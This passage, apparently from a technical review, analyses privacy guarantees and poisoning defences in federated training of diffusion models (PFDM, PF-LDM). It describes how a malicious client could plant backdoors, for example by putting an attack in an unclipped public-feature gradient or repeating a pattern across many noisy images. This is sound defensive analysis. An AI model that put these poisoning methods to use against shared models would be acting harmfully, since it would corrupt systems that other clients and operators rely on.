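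The early version of the paper had better CIFAR-10 scores but almost no privacy for whole images. In that version, Patel and colleagues used t_0 = 100 and reported ε = 45 for each pixel. By the same formula, ε for a whole image of length 15 is about 4,300. On MNIST, with t_0 = 400, they reported ε = 95 for a whole image, which allows one image to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 10⁴¹. They argued that many projects need to protect only specific pixels. But a face or a tumour covers many pixels, and in their MNIST example, protecting just ten raised ε from 5.2 to 72.

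In the early version, which used less noise, PFDM improved FID from 23.67 to 17.31 on CIFAR-10 classes that were rare in a client's data. In the later version, with ε = 10 for whole images, FID improved only from 36.44 to 35.78. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the noise needed for a real privacy guarantee seems to have removed most of the gain.

A successor called PF-LDM adds the noise to compressed codes instead of pixels. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, and a typical autoencoder reduces it to 4,096. At ε = 10, this would cut the noise from about 500 times the length of the clipped signal to about 73 times. *Personalized Federated Training of Latent Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* reports that the method makes it possible to generate high-resolution CelebA-HQ faces and improves results for classes that are rare at some clients. The noise also did less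 damage to codes that separate different kinds of image well. The encoder should be trained on public data, because one trained on private images would need its own privacy guarantee.

### Cheaper privacy and protection against poisoning

When the server clips whole client updates, it helps limit both what the model reveals about honest clients (privacy) and what a malicious client can do to the model (robustness). If clients clip and add noise themselves, they protect only their privacy, because a malicious client can skip both steps.

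With partial fine-tuning, the server can still limit a poisoned client to moving the trained weights by at most C/n per round, but it must reject changes to frozen weights and clip the rest of each update to length C. With LoRA, the effect of a change in matrix B also depends on the size of the entries in matrix A. If those entries are ten times larger, the same change in B moves the model ten times as far. The operator therefore has to measure honest updates again and repeat the attack tests.

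Fine-tuning also starts close to convergence, and backdoors planted at that stage tended to last in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests. Clipping does not protect against a backdoor already planted in the public model.

Adding clients reduces each client's maximum influence, but this helps only if the share of malicious clients also falls. Larger local batches do not change a client's maximum influence.

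Feature differential privacy could give a malicious client a new way to attack. The gradient from public features needs no clipping for privacy, but the server can't check that it came from a blurred image, so the client could put its whole attack in that gradient. The server should therefore still clip the complete update, which gives up part of the method's benefit.

PFDM prevents model replacement because clients never send weights. This is an advantage because in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, an attack that could only corrupt data needed far more attackers. But PFDM alone does not limit poisoned data. A malicious client can upload as many images as it likes, without noise, and can choose what they show because clipping limits only each image's norm.

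Requiring noise would not prevent poisoning. If each image is clipped to a norm of 15, the noise has a standard deviation of about 17 at ε = 10, which hides a pattern in any single image. But if a client repeats the pattern in 10,000 images, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.17. The server can limit the number of images per client, but with five equal clients, one attacker would still supply 20% of the training data. Patel and colleagues did not test poisoning.

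PFDM is also a poor defence against the image theft that Gan and colleagues studied. Software that controls a client could upload the client's private images without noise, and the shared model might then memorise them.

An operator worried only about poisoning has no ε to meet and can leave out the noise. The simplest design is then to start from a public model, train a small set of weights, and have the server clip each update at about the length of an honest one. This keeps the C/n limit on each update's effect on the average and avoids noise that grows with model size. The design still needs testing against image theft, over a run long enough for small malicious changes to add up.
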